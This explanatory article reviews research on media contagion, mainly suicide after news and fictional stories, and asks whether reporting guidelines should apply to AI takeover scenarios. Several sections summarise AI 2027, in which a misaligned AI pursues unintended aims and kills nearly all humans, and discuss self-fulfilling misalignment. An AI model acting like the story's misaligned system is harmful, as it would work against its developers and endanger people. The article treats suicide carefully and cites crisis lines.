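# Media contagion research and responsible-reporting guidelines as models for writing about AI takeover

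## What media contagion is, and why it is raised about AI takeover stories

Media contagion is a rise in some act that results from publicity or stories about earlier acts of the same kind. Researchers have studied it longest in suicide, where it is called the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe whose readers reportedly imitated the hero's death. Later research covered mass shootings and terrorism. This work led to reporting guidelines, which are recommendations to journalists or authors meant to reduce imitation and encourage people in trouble to seek help. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) describes suicide guidelines as typically asking reporters not to glorify the death or discuss the method, and to say where readers can find help. If publicity for some harmful acts produces more of them, should people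 who write stories about AI taking power from humans follow similar rules?

The idea of contagion has been disputed from the start. The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde made imitation central to his account of society. His rival Émile Durkheim, in his 1897 book on suicide, conceded that imitative suicides occur but gave them little weight, and sociologists neglected the subject for decades. David Phillips revived it in the 1970s by comparing suicide rates before and after highly publicised deaths. *Suicide Contagion* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2014) recounts this history and examines how 340 publications used the word. About a fifth used it to mean only that acts had clustered in time or place, and another 11% did not define it clearly. This is a problem because a writer who defines contagion as clustering can cite any cluster as proof of it.

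### AI takeover scenarios and their readers

An AI takeover scenario is a detailed story or forecast in which AI systems take power from humans against their will. A prominent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, through dated chapters that begin in mid-2025. The company builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research, and one of them is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI kills nearly all humans, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

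Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, then scrapping the draft and beginning again. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. They made it as concrete and quantitative as they could because claims about the future are so often vague. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. A vague story could not be graded like this, so a rule asking for less detail would take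 away something these authors value.

The scenario reached the general public the day after its release, when a column in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described it. Later that month, lawyers and policy specialists could hear two of its authors discuss it on a podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). Officials also hear takeover stories. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of the genre, argue that it increasingly shapes policy, and they cite a September 2023 speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction from AI. Because the scenario is on a free website, people looking for ideas about how to do harm can read it too.

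The remaining audience is AI models themselves, which developers train on text from the web. Some researchers suspect that models behave worse because that text describes AI as behaving badly, a hypothesis known as self-fulfilling misalignment. AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, wrote *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* in reply to people who, for this reason, had urged it not to talk about the subject.

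### From a story to a rise in acts

Contagion can be broken into four parts: a story, a susceptible reader, an act the reader can carry out, and a measurable rise in such acts. If any of the first three is missing, no rise follows. If the rise is very small, or the act very rare, it may be impossible to show that a rise occurred.

In *The Contagion of Suicidal Behavior*, Gould and Lake (2013) treat the effect of a report of a suicide as depending on how it portrays the death, who died, and who is reading. Guidelines can therefore recommend changes to how suicides are reported, rather than no coverage at all.

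In the 1960s, the psychologist Ladd Wheeler gave a strict account of contagion, which Cheng and colleagues summarise. Someone who is inclined towards an act but holding back sees another person do it without punishment, and then stops holding back. On this account, a story does not create the inclination. Langman (2016), in *Role Models, Contagions, and Copycats*, takes the same view of school shootings, arguing that knowing about an attacker does not turn anyone into one, but that earlier attacks may encourage a person who is already on a path towards violence.

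The state of mind that makes people susceptible to such stories may also lead them to seek them out. Mohiyeddini (2026) therefore concludes in *When severe violence becomes a script* that resemblance between two acts is weak evidence that one influenced the other. An offender who had read a great deal about an earlier crime might have committed a similar one anyway, and the reading might be a symptom of the same state of mind. Mohiyeddini would look instead for a specific feature of the publicised act that appears in a person's plans or messages only after they encountered the story.

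The reader also has to be able to act. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, point out that a mass shooting is hard to carry out and that a long time often passes between being inspired to commit one and being able to. Such acts may therefore be less prone to short-term contagion than a decision someone can make in seconds.

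Researchers have put most of their effort into the last link. A cluster of acts is not enough to show whether it holds, because several deaths in one institution within a month might reflect bad management that harmed everyone there, without any of the dead having influenced another.

### Four proposed mechanisms

Meindl and Ivy, in *Mass shootings*, object that "contagion" is a convenient metaphor that does not explain how behaviour spreads. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which a story might move a susceptible reader, and four recur.

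Identification means seeing oneself as similar to the person in a story, and researchers think it makes imitation more likely. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* notes that the similarity may be in age or sex, and that admiring the person may have much the same effect.

Learning a method from a story depends on method detail, which is information about how an act was done. This detail may teach readers a new method or only make a known one easier to recall. It does not necessarily make them want to act.

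A reader who comes to see the act as normal has changed their view of what is acceptable. Wide coverage of suicide, for instance, might make it look like an ordinary way of coping with hardship. Cheng and colleagues describe a slower version in which the norms of a whole community shift, affecting even people who never saw the original story.

The expectation of fame plays a role mainly in public violence. Fame gained through violence may reward the attacker and attract imitators. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* explains this in terms of learning theory: a person who badly wants attention learns from the media a rule that connects violence with getting attention.

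These mechanisms call for different remedies. An editor can cut the method from a report to avoid teaching it, but needs a separate step, such as withholding the attacker's name, to limit identification. Their effects should also differ. If a story only teaches a method, more acts could use that method without the total number changing, whereas normalisation should raise the total.

### How researchers look for contagion

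The basic measure is the rate ratio, which is the rate of an event after exposure divided by the rate expected without it. Suppose that a country expects 200 suicides in a month and, after a widely reported death, records 220. The rate ratio is 220/200, or 1.10, which means 10% more. (The published estimate for reports of celebrity suicides is 1.13.)

Counts vary by chance, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. At the usual 95% level, intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95 times in 100. If chance is the only source of variation, the interval around 1.10 in this example runs from about 0.95 to 1.25. It includes 1, so there may have been no rise. In a country ten times as large, with 2,200 deaths against an expected 2,000, the ratio is still 1.10, but the interval narrows to about 1.05 to 1.15 and chance becomes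 a poor explanation for the rise.

Where does the expected number come from? Often from an interrupted time series, a study that projects a trend past a date and compares the projection with what happened. Imagine monthly deaths of 220, 215, 210, 205 and 200, then a prominent story, then 205. Set against the average of the earlier months, which is 210, the last figure looks like a fall. But deaths had been dropping by five a month, so the trend pointed to 195, and 205 is about 5% above that. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, write the standard model as

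Y = β0 + β1T + β2X + β3TX

Here Y is the outcome, T is the time since the study began, and X is 0 before the date in question and 1 after it. β0 is the starting level and β1 is the existing trend, which is −5 in the example. β2 is the sudden jump, here 10, and β3 is any change in the slope. The paper advises researchers to decide which kind of change they expect before they look at the outcome. Someone who tries several shapes and keeps the best fit will eventually find an effect in random noise.

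Confounding occurs when another cause varies along with the one under study. If a large employer shuts down in the week the story runs, the ten extra deaths might be partly due to the lost jobs. The trend mostly accounts for slow changes, such as an ageing population, but not for sudden events. One remedy is a comparison group, perhaps a region that had the same closures but where few people saw the story.

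Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't. If forty teams each studied a story that had no effect, about one would find, by chance, an increase whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1. If only that team published, journal readers would see its result and none of the others. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues tested for this bias by plotting results against their precision, which can reveal a gap where studies that found little or no effect should be.

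### General contagion and copycat acts

Research on violence uses "contagion" in two senses. General contagion is a short-lived rise in the rate of similar acts after one occurs, whoever commits them. A copycat act is modelled on a particular earlier act, possibly years later. Diouane and Silver make a similar distinction, in which the copycat takes a particular earlier attacker as a role model.

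General contagion and copycat acts can each occur without the other. Three attacks in a fortnight could be general contagion even if no attacker had studied an earlier one, provided that publicity for one attack made the next more likely. An attack closely modelled on one from six years earlier is a copycat act, but a study that counts attacks in the month after each event would miss it. A null result from such a study is therefore weak evidence about whether attackers had role models, and an attacker's confession of imitation is weak evidence about whether the overall rate rose. The distinction is not always clear in practice, and Langman warns that "contagion", "copycat" and "role model" may not name clearly distinguishable processes.

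### Where the comparison with AI takeover is weakest

All of this research concerns acts that people have already committed often enough for researchers to count. An AI takeover has never happened, so there is no trend to project and no rate ratio to calculate. Bareis and colleagues say that AI catastrophe stories in general describe futures that can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible.

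The main actor in these stories is also not human. Identification is a relation between a reader and a person in a story, so it is unclear who would identify with a machine. A human reader cannot carry out an AI takeover, though they might assist one or copy a lesser act from the plot. An AI model resembles the protagonist more closely, but it does not follow that a model is susceptible in anything like Wheeler's sense, or that fame could be a reward for it.

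Takeover scenarios also differ from news reports in timing, since they are written before the act they describe and may be attempts to prevent it. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading and how to steer it. Guidelines on reporting suicide were not written for such warnings, and leaving out how a takeover might unfold could remove what readers need to judge or prevent it.

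Evidence about single links in the chain might carry over. Mohiyeddini faced a milder form of the problem with a rare type of killing for which no known study had tested contagion, and classed the findings on suicide and mass shootings as support by analogy only. That analogy was between different human acts. The analogy to AI takeover is more distant, and it extends beyond human psychology when the readers are AI models.

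## How news reports of suicide raise or lower suicides

Before the 1970s, the few researchers who asked whether news of a suicide leads to more suicides got mixed results. One of them studied seven American cities where strikes had stopped the newspapers, expecting suicides to fall. He found no support for this, although Gould and Lake cite a later study of his that did find signs of a fall. None of this early work measured the effect across a whole country.

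Readers in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States or call 116 123 in the United Kingdom. Wikipedia lists crisis lines for other countries.

### Front pages and monthly death counts

*The influence of suggestion on suicide* (Phillips, 1974) was the first study to measure the effect nationally. Phillips listed the suicides reported on the front page of the New York Times between 1947 and 1967 and compared them with monthly American death statistics. He estimated the expected number of suicides for a month by averaging the figures for the same month in the year before and the year after. Using the same month removes the effect of the season, and averaging the years on either side removes any steady trend. For example, two such stories appeared in the first days of November 1965. The Novembers of 1964 and 1966 had 1,639 and 1,665 suicides, so he expected 1,652, and the statistics recorded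 1,710. If a story ran after the 23rd, he used the following month instead, because he assumed an effect would last about two weeks.

Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of 33 cases. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each case, 26 or more rises would occur about 7 times in 10,000. The overall rise was modest, at about 1,300 deaths above the roughly 50,000 expected, or 2.6%. The largest rise, 12%, followed the death of a film star in August 1962.

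Phillips then checked whether the pattern looked like an effect of publicity. Suicides did not rise in the month before a story. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the extra deaths over two months fell in that same month, compared with 47% when it ran in the second half. Suicides also rose more after stories that got more coverage. Stories that never made the front page of the New York Daily News preceded an average of 25 extra deaths, stories that stayed there for two days preceded 35, and the one that stayed for four days preceded 198. But the figures for the longest coverage rest on few cases, since only two stories lasted three days and the four-day story was the film star's death. The British comparison also rests on few cases. Suicides in England and Wales rose by an average of 13.5% after two deaths that the London Daily Mirror put on its front page, and fell slightly,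 on average, after those it did not.

Phillips also considered other explanations for the rise in suicides. If public grief were the cause, suicides should also rise after the death of a president, but they rose after only five of eight such deaths, which is close to what chance would give. Coroners who had just read about a suicide might also have been more likely to record an ambiguous death as one. Accidental deaths and homicides should then have fallen as suicides rose, and Phillips reported no sign of that. He could only partly rule out Durkheim's argument that imitation merely hastens suicides that would have happened anyway. If the stories had hastened deaths by a few weeks, suicides should have dipped in the following months. Phillips found no dip, but he accepted that some people might have died by suicide years later without the story.

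### Recessions and television

*Imitation and Suicide* (1984) addressed a weakness in the control-month method. Averaging the years on either side removes a steady trend but not the effect of a recession that begins and ends between them. If prominent people are also more likely to die by suicide in a downturn, front-page stories and national suicides will rise together even if neither affects the other. The paper extended Phillips's series to 1977 and allowed for the business cycle. It still found a rise after celebrity suicides, but not after front-page suicides in general. The psychologist James Hittner later reanalysed data from two of the classic articles, using a measure that removed what the expected number of suicides already predicted, and found only partial support for the Werther effect.

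Daily data help researchers separate the effect of news coverage from that of slower changes, such as a recession. In *Imitative Suicides*, Bollen and Phillips found that American suicides rose after television news stories about suicide but not before them, and that the effect probably lasted no more than ten days.

Early studies of television news reached conflicting results. In *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), Phillips and a colleague examined 38 nationally televised stories from 1973 to 1979. In the week after the broadcasts, 1,666 teenagers died by suicide, compared with an expected 1,555, a rate ratio of 1.07. The rise was larger when more networks carried the story. Kessler, Downey and Milavsky extended the period to 1984 in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides* (1988) and found no overall association.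 Teenage suicides fell after the newscasts of 1981 to 1984, and the difference between the two periods was too large to attribute to chance. The stories or their audience may have changed, but an effect that reverses in four later years of data is poor evidence that television news in general leads teenagers to imitate the suicides it reports.

### The 2020 meta-analysis

By 2020 there were enough studies to ask which kinds of report precede a rise in suicides and how large the rise is. The most careful answer is a meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, which pools 31 studies selected from more than 8,000 records and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Each study counted deaths before and after non-fictional reports of suicide, with a follow-up of no more than two months.

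Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also rated each study's risk of bias, based mainly on how well it accounted for trends, seasons and other causes. They rated none as low risk. Twenty were at moderate risk and went into the main analyses. The other eleven, including Phillips's, were at serious risk, so the researchers used them only to check whether adding them changed the results.

| Reports and outcome | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Median follow-up |
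| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrity suicide, all suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| Celebrity suicide with the method reported, suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Each extra article on suicide of any kind, all suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

Suppose a country expects 1,000 suicides in the 28 days after a celebrity's death. A ratio of 1.13 means 130 more, with an interval from 80 to 180. If 200 of the expected deaths were by the method the reports described, a ratio of 1.30 means 60 more by that method, with an interval from 36 to 88. That leaves about 70 extra deaths by other methods, on a base of 800. The subtraction is rough, because the two ratios come from different sets of studies. Still, if celebrity reports only taught people a method or reminded them of one, deaths by other methods should not rise. Niederkrotenthaler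 and colleagues make a similar argument, and think the increase is probably explained in part by people identifying with the person who died.

The studies pooled to produce the figure of 1.30 compared the number of suicides by the reported method before and after the news. They did not compare celebrity deaths whose method the press reported with similar deaths whose method it withheld, so the figure does not measure the harm done by printing the method. None of the studies graded the coverage against reporting guidelines. The result fits the view that method detail influences which method people choose, but editors cannot use it to estimate how many deaths omitting that detail would prevent.

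### How far to trust the 13%

The studies behind the average found quite different effects. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results goes beyond chance, was 83.5% for all suicides after celebrity deaths and 72.1% for suicides by the same method. Values around 75% count as high. The ratios for all suicides ranged from 1.05, in a Japanese study of 109 celebrities, to 2.34, in a South Korean study of 15. The average of 1.13 therefore combines quite different situations and is a poor forecast for any particular death.

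Fame seems to explain part of the variation in results. The ratio was 1.17 in studies of entertainers and 1.08 in studies of other celebrities, some of them regional politicians few people would have recognised. Gould and Lake add that rises are less likely after the suicides of criminals. Both findings fit the idea that identification with the dead person matters. But the studies of entertainers were largely the same ones that examined a single death, and single-death studies also averaged 1.17, against 1.08 for studies of several deaths. Researchers may choose to study one death because they have already noticed a jump in suicides after it, which would inflate the result whatever the dead person's profession.

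There were also signs of publication bias. Fewer results than expected fell between no effect and the average, and a formal test for this asymmetry was significant. If studies with null results went unpublished, the true figure is below 13%. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added the studies at serious risk of bias, the ratio fell to 1.10 (1.06 to 1.14). Three of the main studies concerned the same American actor, who died in 2014, and keeping only the best of the three also gave 1.10. In the worked example, a ratio of 1.10 would mean 100 extra deaths instead of 130.

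The sceptics' other main worry is confounding, and the evidence on it is somewhat reassuring. Nine of the 14 celebrity studies adjusted for nothing beyond trends and seasons, and their average was 1.12. The five that adjusted for other possible causes averaged 1.17. If something like rising unemployment had produced the effect, adjustment should have shrunk it, at least where the researchers had measured the right cause.

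The earlier review, in which only 36% of findings showed a rise, covered 55 studies and simply counted each finding as an increase or not. This method can miss real effects in small studies. A real rise of 10% in a small country may not stand out from chance, and a tally of significant results would then record it as no effect. Tallies also depend on which studies the reviewer includes, and later ones were much higher. In *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, 69 of 108 papers showed a positive association. *Suicide and the news and information media* (2018) covers 163 studies, and the vast majority of the 56 on newspapers pointed to a link. None of these tallies measures how large the effect is, which is the main reason to prefer the pooled ratio.

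### Ordinary coverage and social media

The ratio of 1.002 for general reporting indicates almost no effect, which is some evidence against the idea that any mention of suicide is dangerous. The evidence is limited, though, because four of the five studies came from Taiwan and Hong Kong, and most of them covered only the following day. The searches also included every sort of article, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones may have cancelled out.

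The ratio is also per article. If each article multiplied the rate by 1.002, fifty extra articles would raise it by about 10%. Using the ends of the interval, the change could range from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. This is not a forecast, since the effect may not multiply this way, but it shows that the five studies do not rule out harm from very heavy coverage.

Much of this coverage no longer comes from journalists. *Public and mental health professionals' perspectives on social media and suicide exposure* (Bell and Westoby, 2025) reports interviews with people in England whose work includes responding to suicides. One public health official recalled a bystander who stopped a suicide attempt and then posted the exact location. There were eleven attempts there over the next two nights, when one a night was typical. This is one person's recollection, and attempts at a busy location will sometimes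 rise by chance. If the post did contribute, it may be because it named a location, which can be as practical a detail as a method. A 2024 review of 25 social media studies, cited by Bell and Westoby, found evidence of both contagion and protection, but the studies varied too much to combine with confidence.

### When a story introduces a new method

The meta-analysis deliberately excluded 19 reports on methods that were only just emerging, including any method that accounted for less than 5% of suicides before the coverage began. This makes statistical sense, because a single study of such a method could dominate an average. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 expected deaths are by a rare method, and that the number rises to 20 after a story. The rate ratio for that method is 10. Yet the 18 additional deaths, even if none of them replaced a death by another method, raise the total by only 1.8%, which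 would probably go undetected in a study of all suicides.

The best-known example is from Hong Kong, where newspapers gave heavy coverage in November 1998 to a suicide by a method that had been almost unknown there. Within a few years it was one of the most common methods in Hong Kong, and it had spread to Taiwan and other parts of East Asia. This is hard to explain unless information about the method spread too, because people cannot choose a method they have never heard of. It is less certain that the news also raised the total number of suicides, since some of those who died might otherwise have used another method, and unemployment in Hong Kong was rising over the same years.

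The meta-analysis includes a Hong Kong study of all suicides from 1998 to 2005, which covered more than 6,000 newspaper reports. The ratio for suicides on the day after each extra article was 1.001 (0.991 to 1.011), which shows no clear increase. A new suicide method took hold in Hong Kong during those years, but a study that measures only next-day changes in total suicides can miss its effect, because people can still use a widely known method long after the coverage stops.

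National statistics do not show whether the people who died had seen a news story, but researchers can ask people who survived a suicide attempt. Gould and Lake describe a study of 63 people in Taipei who attempted suicide after the death of a young singer, who had used the method that had spread in Hong Kong. Forty-three of them had seen the coverage, and 37% of those, about 16 people, said it had influenced them, although people are not always good judges of what influenced them. After adjustment, the odds of using the singer's method were about seven times as high among those who had seen the coverage.

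Once a method is familiar, another report gives readers less new information. One Taiwanese study in the meta-analysis followed deaths by this method after an entertainer's suicide, using data from 2006 to 2008, when the method had already passed the 5% threshold. The ratio was 1.09, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.51. This is lower than the average of 1.30, as one would expect, but too imprecise to establish a difference. The pooled figures are therefore the wrong guide for a story that gives readers new information. The relevant cases are rare, slow to develop and hard to separate from other events at the time.

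### A model in which suicidal thoughts spread

The studies so far treat the public as a single group that hears a story and reacts. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2024) tries to represent what happens between the hearing and the reaction, using a model adapted from the study of infectious disease. The model divides the American population of N people into those who are not thinking about suicide (B) and those who are (I). It also tracks the public's awareness of people who have recently died by suicide (R), which rises with each death and falls as people forget.

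People move from B to I for reasons that have nothing to do with contagion, at a rate α, and return at a rate μ. Contagion adds to the first of these flows. With b for the birth rate and d for the rate of death from other causes, the equations are

dB/dt = bN + μI − αB − λ₁B − dB

dI/dt = αB + λ₁B − μI − λ₂I − dI

dR/dt = λ₂I − κR

where κ is the rate at which memory fades. Contagion enters through the two remaining terms:

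λ₁ = βI/N + εR/N

λ₂ = γ + τR/N

The first rate, λ₁, is the rate at which people begin to think about suicide through contagion, either from others who are thinking about it (β) or from awareness of a recent death (ε). The second, λ₂, is the rate at which people who already have such thoughts die. It consists of a background rate (γ) plus an amount that depends on awareness of recent deaths (τ). In this model, a celebrity's death can lead more people to think about suicide, or it can make death more likely among those who already do.

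To tell these apart, Shaman and colleagues needed data on both suicidal thoughts and deaths. They used weekly calls to the American crisis line as a stand-in for the thoughts and official statistics for the deaths. An algorithm then adjusted β, ε and τ until the simulated calls and deaths matched the recorded ones. For 2013 and 2014, they initially assumed that about 15.4 million people were thinking about suicide at any time, and that roughly 115 of them died by suicide each day.

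They applied the model to the American actor's death in 2014 and to two celebrity deaths three days apart in 2018. In 2014, τ tripled, β rose about tenfold and ε rose more than a thousandfold. In 2018, the increases in ε and τ were about half as large, and there were about half as many excess deaths. In both cases the contagion rates returned to normal after two weeks, but the number of people thinking about suicide stayed high for longer. This is partly because they assumed a μ of 0.0049 a day, at which a group of people with suicidal thoughts takes about 20 weeks to shrink by half. If that value is roughly right, a short burst of publicity can have effects that a study with a two-week follow-up would miss.

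The enormous rise in ε is less alarming than it sounds because the starting value was tiny. Most people who die by suicide are unknown to almost everyone in the country, so awareness of their deaths barely affects the average American. The starting values also depend on an assumption that contagion accounts for 10% of suicides. Shaman and colleagues took this figure from a study of young people in which 0.8% to 10.3% of suicides fell in clusters. They note that clusters are not the same as contagion and that most Americans are not young.

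The model's use of crisis-line calls is a more serious problem. News reports of a celebrity's suicide often print the crisis line's number, as guidelines recommend. Calls may then rise because more people know the number, even if no more people are having suicidal thoughts, and the increase would appear in the model as contagion. Shaman and colleagues acknowledge that publicity campaigns can affect call volumes. The model is also built to describe contagion, so a good fit does not rule out other explanations for the deaths. Its results may not hold in every country. Suicides also rose in Canada and Australia after the actor's death, but researchers found no significant increase in England and Wales.

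### Stories of people who came through

A news story might move a susceptible reader away from suicide rather than towards it. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to end his life when three boys remind him of other ways to cope. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) introduced the name in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*. They collected 497 items about suicide from Austria's eleven largest newspapers over six months in 2005 and recorded what each contained. They then compared the suicide rate in the week from publication with the rate in a week shortly before it, in the areas where each newspaper had a substantial readership.

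Twenty-six items focused on a person who had considered suicide but had not attempted it. Suicide rates tended to fall after these items, with a correlation of −0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The researchers also used a statistical method to group the items by content. Rates fell on average after only one group, which made up about 9% of the total and typically told of someone who had mastered a crisis. Repeated coverage of the same death and the repetition of myths about suicide were both associated with rises in suicide rates.

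The remaining results do not fit the guidelines well. Suicides also tended to rise after items that quoted experts or gave contact details for a support service, both of which guidelines recommend. The researchers suspect that journalists used experts to lend weight to otherwise sensational stories. Newspapers may also turn to experts and print helpline numbers when suicide is already in the news for some worse reason. Suicides did not rise significantly after items with step-by-step method detail, although they did after items about one particular method.

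The researchers tested about 45 features, and about eleven looked significant, when chance alone should produce about two. But articles published in the same week and region share the same change in suicides, so the 497 articles are not independent observations. *Is the narrative the message?* supports the basic contrast with a larger sample of 6,367 newspaper articles from Toronto between 2011 and 2014. Suicides increased after stories its researchers classed as harmful, which were those about a celebrity's suicide, or about anyone else's if they included the method. Suicides declined after stories that offered something protective, such as alternatives to suicide, without describing any suicidal behaviour.

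Two songs provide sharper tests because each reached a huge audience on known dates. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the national crisis line's number. In *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255"*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) examined the 34 days when the song drew the most attention, after its release and two televised award ceremonies. Over those days the line received 9,915 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%). The interval for the drop in suicides is wide, from 36 to 453 deaths, and its lower end is close to no effect.

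The researchers interpreted the extra calls as people seeking help, while Shaman and colleagues interpreted extra calls after a celebrity's death as a sign of more suicidal thinking. Both interpretations may be right in their own settings, but a rise in calls doesn't show which is correct, so the case for a protective effect depends on the fall in deaths.

The second song may instead have increased suicide attempts among young women. On 9 January 2022 the Belgian singer Stromae performed a song about his own suicidal thoughts live on a French evening news programme, to more than 7 million viewers. In *The impact of the live broadcast of Stromae's song L'enfer*, Notredame, Saint-Dizier and colleagues (2025) found no sudden change in hospital admissions for suicide attempts in the population as a whole, among teenagers or among men aged 20 to 24. Among women aged 20 to 24, admissions rose from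 14.9 to 17.3 a day, starting six days after the broadcast. Calls to the French helpline did not noticeably increase, though the line was only four months old and its traffic was still growing.

Notredame and colleagues suggest that contagion may have gone unchecked because the song offered no hope of improvement and the channel did not mention the helpline. The contrast with Logic's song makes this plausible, but the increase lasted longer than the days or weeks found in other studies of publicity. The figure of 17.3 is an average over the whole period from mid-January 2022 to March 2023, so the analysis detected a lasting increase. Notredame and colleagues also note that suicide attempts among young French women had been rising since the pandemic. A gradual rise of that kind could produce a similar result. The increase also appeared in only one of the four young groups that they tested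 separately.

Neither song's case can show how a story affects the person who hears it. Randomised trials can, because chance decides who sees the story and who sees something else. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (2021), Braun, Till and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Austrian teenagers to watch either a video about a boy who overcame suicidal thoughts by getting help or one on an unrelated subject. They questioned the teenagers before the video, straight afterwards and four weeks later. In a trial of this size, almost certainly nobody in either group would die by suicide within a month, so researchers usually measure suicidal thinking instead of deaths. According to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, the few earlier trials, all in the general population or in online samples, suggest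 that stories of coping reduce suicidal thinking.

*Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites a meta-analysis in which people vulnerable to suicidal thoughts benefited the most from stories of hope and recovery, and personal accounts worked better than other prevention messages. Gould and Lake report that people with severe depression or a recent suicide attempt are the most likely to attempt suicide after a harmful report. If both findings hold, news outlets that stopped covering suicide would spare vulnerable readers the harmful stories but also deprive them of the helpful ones.

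## Whether fictional stories are imitated

The evidence so far concerns real deaths, but most AI takeover scenarios describe events that have not happened. Whether such a story could do harm depends partly on whether people imitate what they know is fiction. Gould and Lake report that news stories about suicide have a stronger effect than fictional ones, perhaps because audiences discount a death that never occurred. But a drama can give viewers many hours to identify with a character. A scenario such as *AI 2027* falls between news and fiction because the company is fictional but the events are presented as a forecast.

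### One series behind the main estimate

Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, applied the approach of the 2020 meta-analysis of news reports to films and television dramas. They screened 3,696 records and kept twelve studies that counted suicides or suicide attempts before and after a broadcast. They judged only four sound enough for the main analysis, two on suicides and two on attempts.

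| Outcome | Rate ratio, two sounder studies (95% interval) | Rate ratio, all six studies (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicides | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.40) |
| Suicide attempts | 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) | 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47) |

The ratio of 1.18 is higher than the 1.13 for news of celebrity suicides, and its interval is narrow. But it comes from two studies of the same event, the release of the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a teenage girl's suicide. One study used American deaths and the other used deaths in the Canadian province of Ontario. Anything else that raised suicides among young North Americans in the spring of 2017 would have raised both ratios, and neither study shows what effect a different drama would have.

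Two of the review's authors had led these two studies, and one of them also helped rate the quality of all twelve. Because the reviewers had the original data, they could rerun both analyses with a separate term for the month of advance publicity, which most of the other studies did not account for. They had good reason to give low ratings to the other four suicide studies, which lacked basic features such as an adjustment for long-term trends. Still, the estimate would be more credible if outsiders had rated the studies.

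Those four studies covered very different material. One looked at 15 storylines in American soap operas of 1977, only two of which included a death. Another followed a BBC series about a suicide prevention service. The only study to find a rise concerned a German series about a student's suicide, first shown in 1981 and repeated in 1982. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from dramas that centre on the death of a character viewers identify with. Their explanation fits the research on celebrities, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and there are too few studies to test it.

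The two sounder studies of suicide attempts both estimated a rise, but the sizes differed so much that the pooled interval runs from a 16% fall to a doubling. Adding the weaker studies narrows the interval, but those studies are less reliable. The reviewers also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished, more clearly for suicides than for attempts.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

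Before she dies, the girl in the series records an account of the people she blames. Netflix released all thirteen episodes on 31 March 2017. Suicide prevention experts objected to the explicit scene of her death and to the suggestion that asking for help is futile. Netflix cut the scene in 2019.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, analysed monthly American deaths from 2013 to 2017. After allowing for the season and the existing upward trend, they found that suicides among 10- to 17-year-olds in April 2017 were 29% above the expected level (interval 9% to 53%). Suicides among older people did not rise significantly. Homicides of young people, which a drama about suicide should not affect, did not change either, which makes a general disturbance that month a less likely explanation for the rise.

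They also used a second method, which forecasts each month from the months before it, and estimated 195 extra deaths between April and December. Their interval of 168 to 222 is too narrow. It is about what one would get if 195 were the total number of deaths. About 1,350 people of that age died by suicide in those nine months, and chance alone can move a count of that size by about 70 in either direction, before allowing for error in the forecast. Only 58 of the 195 extra deaths fell in April. The other 137 were spread over the next eight months, which could reflect a lasting effect or a forecast that was too low all year.

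Two results fit poorly with the idea that the series was responsible. Bridge and colleagues had predicted a larger effect in girls, because the main character is a girl. But the rise among boys was 35%, while the 15% rise among girls could easily have been chance. Suicides were also above the forecast in March, when Netflix had released a trailer but did not release the series until the last day of the month.

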